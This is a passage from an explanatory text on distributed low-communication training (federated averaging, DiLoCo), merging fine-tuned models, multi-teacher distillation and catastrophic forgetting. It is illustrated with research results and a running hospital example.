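| Steps between averages | Shared weight | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 42.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 49.6 |
| Until each copy is finished | 5.0 | 62.5 |

Averaging can give much worse results in real networks, which have many weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging meets this condition by sending every phone the same weights at the start of each round.

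### When the learners see different things

To measure how differences between phones' data affect training, McMahan and colleagues divided images of digits among 100 simulated phones. In one version, they shuffled the images before dividing them. In the other, most phones had images of only two digits, such as threes and sevens. The table shows how many rounds the shared model needed to reach 99% accuracy.

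| Local steps per round | Shuffled images | Mostly two digits per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

Long local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 35 when the images were shuffled, but by a factor of only 2.8 when each phone had images of just two digits. In the two-digit case, taking five local steps instead of one doubled the number of rounds. Still, it is surprising that averaging worked at all when each copy had seen so little of the task.

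Local training can work better when the phones hold different kinds of data. In another test, each simulated phone held the lines of one character from Shakespeare's plays, and the model learned to predict the next letter. Local training cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41. When the lines were shuffled and shared out evenly, local training cut the number only from 2,488 to 192. The researchers suspect that local training was especially useful in the first case because a few characters had very long parts.

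The simplest remedy for drift is to average more often, which requires more communication. McMahan and colleagues found that very long local training could make the Shakespeare model stop improving or get worse, and suggested shortening it as training goes on. Other methods change the local training itself. FedProx, for example, penalises each copy for moving away from the shared weights. In the example with one weight, a strong penalty brings the result close to 8, but the copies then move only a little each round.

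SCAFFOLD subtracts from each copy's gradient the difference between that copy's usual gradient and the average. At w = 8, copy A's gradient is 8, copy B's is −8 and the average is 0. After the correction both gradients are 0, so the copies stay at w = 8 however long they train.

### 500 steps between exchanges

Connections between data centres are much slower than those between chips within one. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication", adapted federated averaging to these slower connections. Each of eight workers trained its own copy of a language model for 500 steps. The system then averaged the changes in their weights and applied them to the shared model with momentum, meaning it also added part of the changes from earlier rounds. This moves the shared weights faster in directions that stay consistent from round to round.

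DiLoCo without the momentum is federated averaging. If the copies are averaged only once, at the end of training, it becomes the same averaging that engineers use to merge finished models.

Douillard and colleagues compared DiLoCo with other ways to train a model of 150 million weights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

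| Method | Time | Computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchange after every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, exchange every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than the eight workers that exchanged gradients after every step. It also achieved, in an eighth of the time, 80% of the improvement that a single worker got from the same amount of computing. The single worker learned more, perhaps because each of its steps built on all the previous ones.

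DiLoCo worked well even when its workers trained on different kinds of data. When the researchers sorted web pages into eight groups by similarity and gave each worker one group, the final perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.08 when they divided the pages at random. But all the groups were web text and all the workers were predicting the next word, so their data may have differed less than the digits did.

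Adding more workers soon made little difference. With 64 workers instead of eight, the model trained on eight times as much data, but perplexity fell only to 14.96. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reproduced the method and trained a model across three countries. It found that extra workers didn't speed up early training as they do in data-parallel training.

### The price of more copies and longer gaps

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes, using different numbers of copies that exchanged changes every 30 steps. The table shows the percentage difference in final loss compared with data-parallel training on the same amount of text.

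| Weights in model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| 550 million | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| 10 billion | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | – |

Splitting the training among more copies made the result worse, though less so for larger models. A single copy did slightly better than data-parallel training. It has nothing to average, so this advantage must come from the momentum. Comparing several copies with data-parallel training therefore understates the harm from averaging. At 2.4 billion weights, eight copies had a loss 1.5% higher than one copy with the same kind of momentum.

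A 1.1% increase in loss is significant because loss falls very slowly as models grow. Charles and colleagues estimate that, in data-parallel training, loss is proportional to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of weights. By this formula, a model 11% smaller would have a loss about 1.1% higher. They trained each model on 20 tokens per weight, so the smaller model would also have trained on 11% fewer tokens. Using eight copies therefore raised the loss about as much as training with a fifth less computing.

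Longer gaps between exchanges also raised the loss, though less in larger models. In DiLoCo's own tests, an exchange every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

The most worrying result comes from nanochat, a small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained its model of about 550 million weights with eight workers that exchanged changes every 100 steps. The base model scored 0.179 on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 0.207 after data-parallel training. The gap widened after fine-tuning for conversation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the DiLoCo model scored 24.7%, about what guessing would give, while the data-parallel model scored 33.0%.

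Switching back to data-parallel training for the later stages didn't help. The researchers concluded that the copies' internal representations had diverged in a way that later training could not repair.

The set-up may partly explain the result. Acker and colleagues' base model had a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the conventional one, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same size with eight copies. Google DeepMind's researchers also tested a newer version of DiLoCo on models with five billion weights and saw no such collapse. After fine-tuning, their model scored lower than the conventional one on a harder version of MMLU (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). They argue that DiLoCo must match conventional training from the start, because fine-tuning won't close the gap. The nanochat result therefore seems to reflect problems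 with small or poorly tuned runs more than a general limit on averaging.

### Training that continues when a data centre fails

In DiLoCo, as in data-parallel training, every copy has to wait for the slowest, so one broken chip can hold up all the others. Google DeepMind's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes the wait (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026).

The system divides the model's weights into 24 fragments. At each step, every learner (a group of chips training one copy) sends one fragment to a central program and keeps training. About two steps later, it replaces its copy of that fragment with the new shared version. The central program can proceed with a fragment from just one learner, but it waits briefly for the others if there is time. A learner that has processed more text counts for more in the average. After a long outage, a learner copies its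 weights from a working one before it rejoins.

The researchers also had to change the averaging. They found that the learners' changes were almost at right angles to one another, so averaging shrank them. For example, one learner might raise the first of two weights by 1 while another raises the second by 1. Each change has a length of 1, but their average, 0.5 in each weight, has a length of only 0.71. With 16 learners, the average would be a quarter as long as each learner's change. Decoupled DiLoCo averages the directions and the lengths separately, then combines them. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2% to 33.6%.

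In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that, in simulations with eight data centres, its system needed connections of 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data-parallel training. These figures are for a model with five billion weights, trained on chips that spend 95% of their time computing. Without compressing each number from 16 bits to four, the system would need 3.3 gigabits per second.

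Another simulation had 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of its time on useful training. The fairer comparison is with a newer kind of conventional training that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure, which spent 58%. Conventional training without that ability spent 27%.

In real training runs, the models' average benchmark accuracy was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data-parallel training. Google DeepMind also trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training was more than 20 times as fast as data-parallel training over the same connections. The researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth in advance.

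### Fewer bits, almost the same learning

Hinton compared digital minds with people by counting the bits they exchange. But the number of bits exchanged is a poor measure of how much copies learn from one another's data. DiLoCo's workers communicated 500 times less often than workers in data-parallel training, yet produced a slightly better model.

Decoupled DiLoCo is further evidence that most of the bits in a conventional exchange contribute very little. It can use connections 236 times slower than the conventional method needs, though this is partly because it sends data while the chips are computing. If the conventional method uses 16 bits per weight, the number of bits falls by a factor of about 96, because each learner sends one fragment in 24 and uses a quarter as many bits for each number. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

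Exchanging more bits can also improve a model very little. With 64 DiLoCo workers, the system exchanged eight times as many bits as with eight workers, but perplexity was only 0.4% lower.

Engineers can leave out only so much of what workers send before the model gets worse. In Decoupled DiLoCo, compressing each number to four bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but compressing to two bits raised it by 32%. The number of workers can matter too. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025) tried sending only the parts of each update that change fastest. With two workers, this cut DiLoCo's traffic from 94 to 6.7 gigabytes and raised perplexity only from 35.35 to 35.48. With four workers, traffic fell by less and perplexity rose from 33.33 to 35.48.

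Even 0.84 gigabits per second is 84 million times Hinton's estimate for human conversation, but that doesn't mean the copies learn 84 million times as much from each other as people do. A better measure would be how much more experience a learner would have needed to do equally well alone. By that measure, a few words about banister rail saved a laser laboratory perhaps six months, while going from eight DiLoCo workers to 64 added very little.

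### One goal and regular resets

These systems are the closest thing yet to Hinton's copies that learn from different data and pool the results. But they differ in important ways from a group of AI instances doing different jobs.

Every DiLoCo worker learns to predict the next word, whatever text it reads, so an improvement in one copy is likely to help the others. Hospitals that train a shared model, however, may want different things from it. If one hospital writes doses in milligrams and another in tablets, the averaged model may use either, unless its input includes the hospital's name.

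Every few dozen or few hundred steps, each learner also replaces its own weights with the shared ones, so what it learned alone survives only as part of the average. By contrast, a surgeon who teaches a colleague loses none of her own skill. The resets keep the copies from drifting too far apart to be averaged, but also keep any copy from becoming a specialist.

On the other hand, the learners don't have to share their raw data, which would suit hospitals. The hospitals would still need a source of right answers, as the keyboard has. In every use that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes, the answers can be inferred from what users do, such as the words they type. A doctor's corrections to a draft could provide right answers in the same way.

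But privacy makes mistakes harder to trace. If one hospital's letters contain a wrong dose, the shared model can learn the error. The other hospitals can't inspect the letters, and with secure aggregation, even the server can't identify which hospital's update contained the error.

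## Merging models trained for different tasks

A hospital may have two models that started from the same base model but, unlike DiLoCo's workers, learned different jobs. One learned to write discharge letters and the other to assign the diagnosis codes that insurers require. The hospital can try to merge them, which means combining their weights arithmetically, without any further training. The merged model is sometimes nearly as good as both originals, but sometimes it can barely write a sentence.

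### Adding and cancelling skills

The standard method, task arithmetic, begins by subtracting the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model. The difference is a task vector, a list of how much fine-tuning changed each weight. If the base weights are w₀ and the fine-tuned weights are w₁ to w_K, the task vectors are τ₁ = w₁ − w₀ and so on, and the merged model is

w₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K).

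The number λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on examples held back for testing.

Suppose the base model has only two weights, both 0.50. Training on letters changes them by +0.20 and −0.10, and training on diagnosis codes changes them by 0 and +0.10. Suppose also that writing letters depends almost entirely on the first weight and assigning diagnosis codes on the second. With λ = 1, the merged weights are 0.70 and 0.50. The merged model writes letters as well as the letters model, because its first weight is the same. But its second weight is back at the base value, so it assigns codes no better than the base model.

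With λ = ½, the merge is a plain average of the two models, and the merged model's weights are 0.60 and 0.50. It has only half the change it needs for letters, and it still can't code. A larger λ would strengthen the letter-writing, but no value of λ can restore the coding skill, because the two changes to the second weight add up to zero.

### Why merging works, and what goes wrong

McMahan and colleagues' digit networks averaged well only when they had started from the same random weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base model share more than a starting point, because they also share all of the base model's training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which treats the loss as the height of a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights. The base model lies in a broad valley, and fine-tuning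 usually moves it a short way within that valley, so the average of two fine-tuned models, which is the point halfway between them, is in the valley too. Networks with different random starts tend to end up in different valleys, with a ridge between them.

But fine-tuning on letters doesn't show what happens to the model's other abilities. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small image model that read house numbers in photographs with 97.6% accuracy. When they added the task vectors of seven models trained for other image tasks, accuracy fell to 41.0%. Averaging would also have weakened the model's own task vector, but here they left it at full strength. The other models' task vectors must therefore have caused the entire drop, an effect called interference.

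Ramesh and colleagues then trained each of the seven models a little more, so that it would keep giving the same outputs on its own task and match the base model on the other tasks. When they added the new task vectors to the house-number model, it still had an accuracy of 94.9%. The extra training needs example inputs from the other tasks, but not the correct answers. The hospital would therefore have to know which jobs it wanted to combine and have some data from each.

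Some skills conflict more than others. *USA* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models trained separately on maths, science and code. The maths model scored 35.5% on maths tests. Averaging it with the code model raised this to 39.0%, but averaging it with the science model lowered it to 32.8%. Merging the maths and science models also lowered the science score, from 48.4% to 45.4%. Three more elaborate merging methods did no better than the separate models on this pair.

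Training one model on maths and science data together also gave lower scores than training on either alone, so averaging can't be the only cause. Zhong and colleagues found that maths and code training mostly changed different weights, while maths and science training often changed the same weights by similar amounts. They argue that this overlap causes the conflict, but three subjects are too few to establish a general rule.

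### Four ways to reduce interference

Researchers have developed many ways to process task vectors so that they conflict less. One method, TIES, first sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. For each weight, it then finds whether the positive or the negative changes are larger in total, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three models change a weight by +0.30, +0.10 and −0.20, a plain average raises it by about 0.07, while TIES discards the −0.20 and raises it by 0.20.

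DARE drops weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the others by ten. Two models that each keep a random tenth of their changes overlap in only about 1% of the weights. The disadvantage is that the remaining changes are much larger than any the models learned in training.

Two other methods, TSV and Iso-C, work on whole layers. The changes to a layer form a table of numbers, which can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. TSV keeps only the strongest patterns from each task and adjusts them so that different tasks' patterns overlap less. Iso-C adds the tasks' tables together, then gives every pattern in the total the average strength, so that no pattern outweighs the others. For example, strengths of 9, 2 and 1 all become 4.

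*Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on image classifiers. The table shows the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of what the separate models achieved on their own tasks. The first row gives the same figure for the base model without fine-tuning.

| Method | Small model, 8 tasks | Small model, 20 tasks | Large model, 8 tasks | Large model, 20 tasks |
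|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.4 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Plain average | 72.9 | 67.4 | 84.4 | 76.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 76.1 | 67.1 | 89.6 | 78.5 |
| TIES | 80.4 | 68.5 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| TSV | 92.2 | 84.3 | 96.9 | 92.0 |
| Iso-C | 92.5 | 80.6 | 98.3 | 90.9 |

With 20 tasks, averaging the small models was barely better than not fine-tuning at all. TSV and Iso-C kept far more accuracy, especially in the large model, but their accuracy also fell as the number of tasks grew.

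In this benchmark, the software is told which task each image belongs to. That makes merging less useful, because the software could switch between specialist models instead. Georgakilas and colleagues tried a lightweight form of switching that left the base model's weights alone and learned a short input, or prompt, for each task. With 20 tasks, the small model classified 81.7% of images correctly this way, compared with 76.1% for the best merge. Similarly, a hospital that knows which requests are for letters could load an adapter for letters. Merging makes more sense when one request needs both skills, or when the software can't determine which skill a request needs.

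A merged language model can score almost as well on average as the specialists it was made from, though it may do much worse on some tasks. When Ramesh and colleagues merged five versions of Llama 3.1 with task arithmetic, the merged model averaged 65.1, compared with 66.5 for the separate specialists on their own subjects. The score for following instructions fell from 60.8 to 48.8, while the score on a safety test rose from 84.6 to 90.9.

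### When the merged model is worse than the base

Some merges of language models fail much more badly. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) studied a merge of two specialists based on Qwen2.5-7B, one for maths and one for code. The base model averaged 68.0% on six general tests, and the merged model averaged 49.5%. On a set of difficult maths problems, the maths specialist scored 53.6%, the code specialist 41.4% and the merged model 5.8%.

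The researchers had merged the models cautiously, shrinking the longer task vector to the length of the shorter one and then adding only a quarter of each to the base. When they added half of each, the average score fell to 28.8%. Perplexity rose from 8.6 to about 460,000, which means the model had lost almost all ability to predict text.

Lee and colleagues wanted to predict such failures from the weights alone. Their measure of interference at each weight is the variance of the models' changes, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

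I = (τ₁² + … + τ_K²)/K − [(τ₁ + … + τ_K)/K]².

In the hospital's two-weight model, the changes to the second weight are −0.10 and +0.10. Their squares average 0.01 and the changes average zero, so I = 0.01. The changes to the first weight are +0.20 and 0, which gives I = 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. I is the same for both weights, even though the changes to the second cancel out and the change to the first only gets weaker. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of the interference comes from changes in opposite directions.

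The score for a planned merge is

c√(I/K),

where I is now an average over many weights and c is the fraction of the average task vector that engineers plan to add. (In the task arithmetic formula, λ = c/K.) The score rises when the models disagree more or when engineers apply more of the changes. For a model with seven billion weights, an ordinary processor can calculate the interference in about two minutes.

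Lee and colleagues tried 22 merges of two to eight specialist models each, from four model families. Seven performed far worse than the base model, and the other 15 performed about as well or better. Flagging merges that scored above 0.0019 caught five of the seven failures and raised no false alarms. The exact threshold hardly matters, because those five all scored above 0.004 and the harmless merges all scored below 0.0003.

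The researchers also used the score to predict the results of 14 merges before testing them, and got 12 right. Nine of the merges were harmless, so this was only three more than they would have got right by always predicting "harmless". They predicted three of the five failures. The other two were a merge of the maths specialist with a finance specialist, and one of the code specialist with a version of itself trained to follow instructions. Both merged models scored about 30 points below the base.

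Four of the five failures the score caught in the full set of 22 involved a Qwen code specialist, so the threshold may work less well for other kinds of models. Still, the score did better than measures of how often the models' changes point in opposite directions. Those conflicts, which TIES tries to resolve, were if anything more common in the harmless merges.

### A repair that gives up most of the new skill

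Lee and colleagues' repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then removes the parts of the average that could be noise. In each layer it calculates a cut-off,

t = σ√(2 ln n),

where σ is the square root of the layer's average interference and n is its number of weights. In a layer with ten million weights, t is about 5.7σ. PRISM sets any averaged change smaller than t to zero and moves larger ones towards zero by t. If this would leave almost nothing, it lowers the cut-off so that about 0.1% of the changes survive.

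The base model's average score was 68.0% before the maths and code merge. Plain averaging lowered it to 49.5%, and PRISM brought it back to 67.8%. But PRISM kept so little of the merge that its change to the base model was only 2.2% as large as the plain average's. When the researchers instead multiplied every change in the plain average by 0.022, the model scored 68.1%. Almost any method that brings the merged model back close to the base will prevent the drop in score.

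PRISM seems to keep a little of the code specialist's skill. On one coding test of 164 problems, it scored 65.9%, compared with 62.8% for the base model and 62.2% for the simple shrinking, a difference of about five problems. On the difficult maths problems it scored 30.2%, well below the maths specialist's 53.6%. It also didn't improve the two failures that the score missed. PRISM keeps the plain average when most of the interference comes from one model changing a weight that the others leave unchanged, because those changes may contain useful knowledge.

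PRISM can also undo the gains from a good merge. Averaging two Llama specialists raised the score from the base model's 59.3% to 62.6%, but applying PRISM lowered it to 59.6%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using it only when the interference score is above the threshold. Their tests don't cover safety, so a merged model could pass them all and still be more likely to help with dangerous requests than before.

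### Specialists that learn more are harder to merge

To find out when a pair of models becomes unsafe to merge, Lee and colleagues trained two specialist models, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion tokens, merging them was still harmless. The interference score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, and they estimated that it would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens.

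Training then continued with steps five times as large. Within another billion tokens, both specialists had improved at predicting text in their own fields, but the model made by averaging their weights was now 20.3 points worse than the base model on the general tests. This is a serious problem for the idea of having many copies learn different jobs and then pool their knowledge, because the longer the copies work apart, the more they have to share and the harder their weights are to combine.

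Engineers can also train specialist models in ways that make them easier to merge. Georgakilas and colleagues first learned a prompt for each image task and then fine-tuned the model with that prompt in place. Because the prompt had already partly adapted the model to the task, fine-tuning changed the weights less. The separate models were about as accurate as those trained the usual way, but a plain average of 20 small ones kept 89.7% of their accuracy, compared with 67.4% under the usual training. TSV kept 84.3% when merging ordinary models, so changing the training helped more than changing the merging method.

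Zhong and colleagues took a different approach, which they call USA. They first trained normally for a short period and recorded which weights changed most. For the rest of the training, they calculated each step as if those weights had moved in the most harmful direction, so that the model learned to work even when a merge changed them. The science model scored 53.5% after they averaged it with the maths model, compared with 45.4% without the special training and 48.4% for ordinary science training alone. The main drawback is that whoever trains the specialists has to plan for the merge, which a hospital that downloads finished models cannot control.

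### Why the fifth expert adds less than the second

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied how much each additional specialist contributes. They trained experts in nine subjects, including algebra, physics and code, from base models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They then made 10,866 merged models from different combinations and found that the average loss closely follows

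L = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where k is the number of experts, L∞ is the loss that the merge would approach with an unlimited supply of them, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, a second expert removes half of A, the part of the loss that adding experts can reduce. Going from five experts to six removes only a thirtieth of it. In the experiments, most of the improvement came from the first five or six.

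Adding experts has diminishing returns for much the same reason that adding people to a poll does. Each task vector has a part shared by all the experts and a part specific to one. Averaging k vectors keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the rest by k. As k grows, the loss approaches L∞, which is lower for larger models.

Wang and colleagues found that merging more experts lowers the loss, whereas the merged image classifiers lost accuracy as the number of tasks grew. The results are compatible because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested on the same subjects however many experts they merged, so an additional expert could help with a subject the others didn't cover. In the image benchmark, each new model added a task that the merged model also had to do well.

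### DiLoCo as repeated merging

Horoi and colleagues noticed that task arithmetic looks very much like one round of DiLoCo. Suppose R workers start from shared weights w and finish the round with weights w₁ to w_R. Without momentum, the new shared weights are

w + η[(w₁ − w) + … + (w_R − w)]/R.

This is the formula for task arithmetic, with w as the base model and λ = η/R. Each worker's change is a task vector, and DiLoCo merges the models again after every round. Horoi and colleagues call this an analogy. The formulas match exactly only when DiLoCo leaves out its usual momentum. DiLoCo's workers also all learn the same task, while merging usually combines models trained for different tasks.

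If the analogy is useful, better merging methods should also improve DiLoCo. The researchers tested this on a language model with 178 million weights, using eight workers that exchanged changes every 30 steps. TIES and DARE gave almost the same loss as plain averaging, while TSV raised it by 5.6%. Iso-C lowered the loss from 2.990 to 2.929, below the 2.950 that DiLoCo reached with momentum.

Horoi and colleagues then added momentum to Iso-C and called the result IsoLoCo. With eight workers, its loss was 0.3% higher than with data-parallel training, compared with 2.4% higher for DiLoCo. With 128 workers, the gap was 9.7% for IsoLoCo and 16.5% for DiLoCo. Every run used the same total amount of text and computing, so these gaps show how much dividing the work raised the loss. With 128 workers, each one processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, which made its changes very noisy.

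Most of the benefit came from weakening the few strongest patterns in the combined change, which had apparently been dominating the average. When the researchers reduced those and left the weak ones unchanged, the loss with eight workers was 2.894, nearly as low as IsoLoCo's 2.889.

It is unclear how much IsoLoCo would help with the largest models. With eight workers, its loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's at 178 million weights, but only 1.2% lower at one billion, the largest size tested. IsoLoCo also reduces the drawback of using many workers without removing it, since 128 workers still learned less from the same text than eight did.

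### Specialists as teachers

Engineers can also combine specialists by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Several AI companies now use a version called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer to each question, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialist in that subject. This is much like Dong and colleagues' training on Frozen Lake, except that the teachers are specialists.

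In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this with merging and with joint training. They used reinforcement learning to train specialists in maths, following instructions and software engineering, all from the same starting model of 30 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of software problems each combined model solved, and the average share of the specialists' improvement it kept across the three subjects.

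| Method | Software problems solved (%) | Improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.8 | 0 |
| Separate specialists | 51.2 | 100 |
| Plain average | 39.6 | 33 |
| Task arithmetic | 48.8 | 86 |
| One model trained on each subject in turn | 47.8 | 78 |
| One model trained on all subjects together | 48.8 | 88 |
| Distillation | 50.4 | 94 |

Task arithmetic came within two percentage points of joint training, but the plain average was far worse, so the result depends heavily on how strongly engineers apply the changes. Task arithmetic kept all of the improvement in following instructions but only 73% of the improvement in maths, while distillation kept at least 91% in every subject.

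Ma and colleagues report that distillation needed about 25,000 to 30,000 examples per subject to match the specialists in instruction following and software, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. These figures exclude the training that produced the specialists, so they don't show that distillation needs less training overall. The main saving is in time, because different teams can train the specialists in parallel.

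### Merging first and distilling afterwards

A merged model can also be the student in distillation. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, tested this with five specialists that work with text and images, in subjects such as reading documents and finding buttons on a screen. The base model averaged 58.1, and the best specialist for each subject averaged 70.9. An equal merge of the specialists, using DARE, scored 67.6, and 50 rounds of distillation from the same specialists raised its score to 69.8.

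Distillation from the base model was much slower, taking 200 rounds to match what the merge had achieved without any training. The merge also beat a single model given supervised training on all five subjects, which scored 65.9. But the specialists had also received reinforcement learning, and two of them had started from models already trained on several subjects. These differences favour the merge, so the comparison doesn't show that merging is generally better than joint training.

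### What AI companies use

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, relied on merging to build its model Command A. According to *Command A* (2025), the company trained six expert models from one starting model, one each for code, safety, maths, document search, languages and long texts. It merged them, trained six new experts from the result by reinforcement learning, and merged those too. A final round of training improved the model's writing style. Cohere's teams could work in parallel and change the balance between skills by merging the experts again in different proportions.

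Most of the later reports describe distillation. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights. Ma and colleagues report that the combined model matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests and trailed them by at most 2.2 points on the other two. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate experts for areas such as maths, coding and following instructions, then combined them by distillation. *Motif 3* (2026) reports combining seven specialists in the same way, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports combining two, one trained for work as an agent and the other for helpfulness and safety.

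*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models that used this method. A hospital that downloads K3 therefore gets skills that Moonshot first trained into several separate models. But Moonshot combined those skills before it released K3, and it controlled all the separate models and their training.

Distillation works best when the teachers and the student have a common origin. Ma and colleagues found that this was critical for stable training, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that results can suffer when a teacher behaves too differently from the student. *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out that a subject with long answers can take up more of the training than engineers intended, because it supplies more words to learn from.

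Distillation also needs more hardware than merging. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each. They didn't all fit on the accelerators, so the system kept them in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time. Each answer went to only one specialist, so the amount of computation didn't grow with the number of specialists.

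If the hospital later adds a third model that schedules appointments, it can calculate a new merge from the three task vectors and only has to test the result. With distillation, it has to train the student again, and it should include letters and diagnosis codes in that training so that the student doesn't lose those skills.

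## Why new learning overwrites old: forgetting in a single network

If the hospital then trained its letters model only on scheduling appointments, the model could become much worse at writing letters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Unlike conflicts between merged models, it can happen in a single network that learns one thing after another. Any system that pools many instances' experience in one model has to deal with it, because new lessons keep arriving. Continual learning is the attempt to keep learning without losing earlier abilities.

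### Seventeen sums

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first clearly demonstrated this forgetting in 1989. They taught a neural network 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 3 + 1 and 1 + 8, until it got them all right. Then they taught it 17 sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After 10 trials it was 1%, and after 15 the network got none of the old sums right.

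People forget too, but usually less abruptly. In an older experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learn a new word to go with each nonsense word. Learning the new pairs interfered with their memory of the old ones, which they forgot gradually.

A network with two weights shows how the damage happens. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. The old task is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and the network does this with both weights at 0.5. The new task is to output 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. At first the network outputs 0.5, which is 0.5 too high. The gradient is therefore 0.5 for w₁ and zero for w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output when the second input is 0.

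With a step size of 0.2, the first step lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.4. That improves the network's performance on the new task, but its output on the old task falls from 1 to 0.9. After many steps w₁ is close to 0, so the network does the new task almost perfectly and outputs about 0.5 on the old one.

The network could have done both tasks with w₁ at 0 and w₂ at 1. Training didn't reach those weights because raising w₂ would not have reduced the error on the new example. So a network can forget even when it has plenty of capacity for both skills.

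Stopping earlier would have preserved more of the old task, but the network would have learned less of the new one. Researchers call this a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. A frozen model, for example, is perfectly stable but can't learn anything new. French points out that every model of memory faces this trade-off, including models of human memory.

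### Mixing old examples with the new

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, alternating between the tasks moves the weights to 0 and 1. Each time the new example lowers w₁, the old example raises both weights a little, and w₂ keeps the increase.

French describes something similar in rats that learned how long to wait for food. In one experiment, rats learned a 40-second wait, then an 8-second wait, then the 40-second wait again. They took as long to relearn the 40-second wait as if they had never known it. Rats that had learned both waits together could switch between them quickly.

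Replay also works for language models. The online overview *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that Ibrahim and colleagues continued training models of up to 10 billion weights on new text, with a small share of the old text mixed in. They also raised the step size, which developers normally reduce towards the end of training, and then lowered it again. Together, these steps matched the results of retraining on all the old and new text. In a project at Apple that used 114 snapshots of the web from different years, similar methods matched full retraining with roughly a third to a half of the computing.

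But replay protects only what the old examples cover. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which π0, the robot model that Yu and colleagues also started from, learned tasks in sequence with replay. The model forgot almost nothing under familiar conditions, but when conditions differed from those in training, its performance on the old tasks got much worse as it learned new ones. Testing only under familiar conditions would have missed this loss.

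Replay also requires keeping the old data. *Hypnos* (2026), a system for small devices, uses latent replay, which stores a network's intermediate results instead of the original inputs. A hospital, though, may have to delete patients' letters.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to replay old data without storing it. Training tends to settle on weights that separate categories by the widest possible margin, and those weights depend on particular training examples. The researchers work backwards from the weights to reconstruct some of the old data, then mix it with the new. They report large gains on public datasets and on machine data from Bosch. The method might worry a hospital, because it suggests that deleting the letters doesn't always remove them from the model.

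### Protecting the important weights

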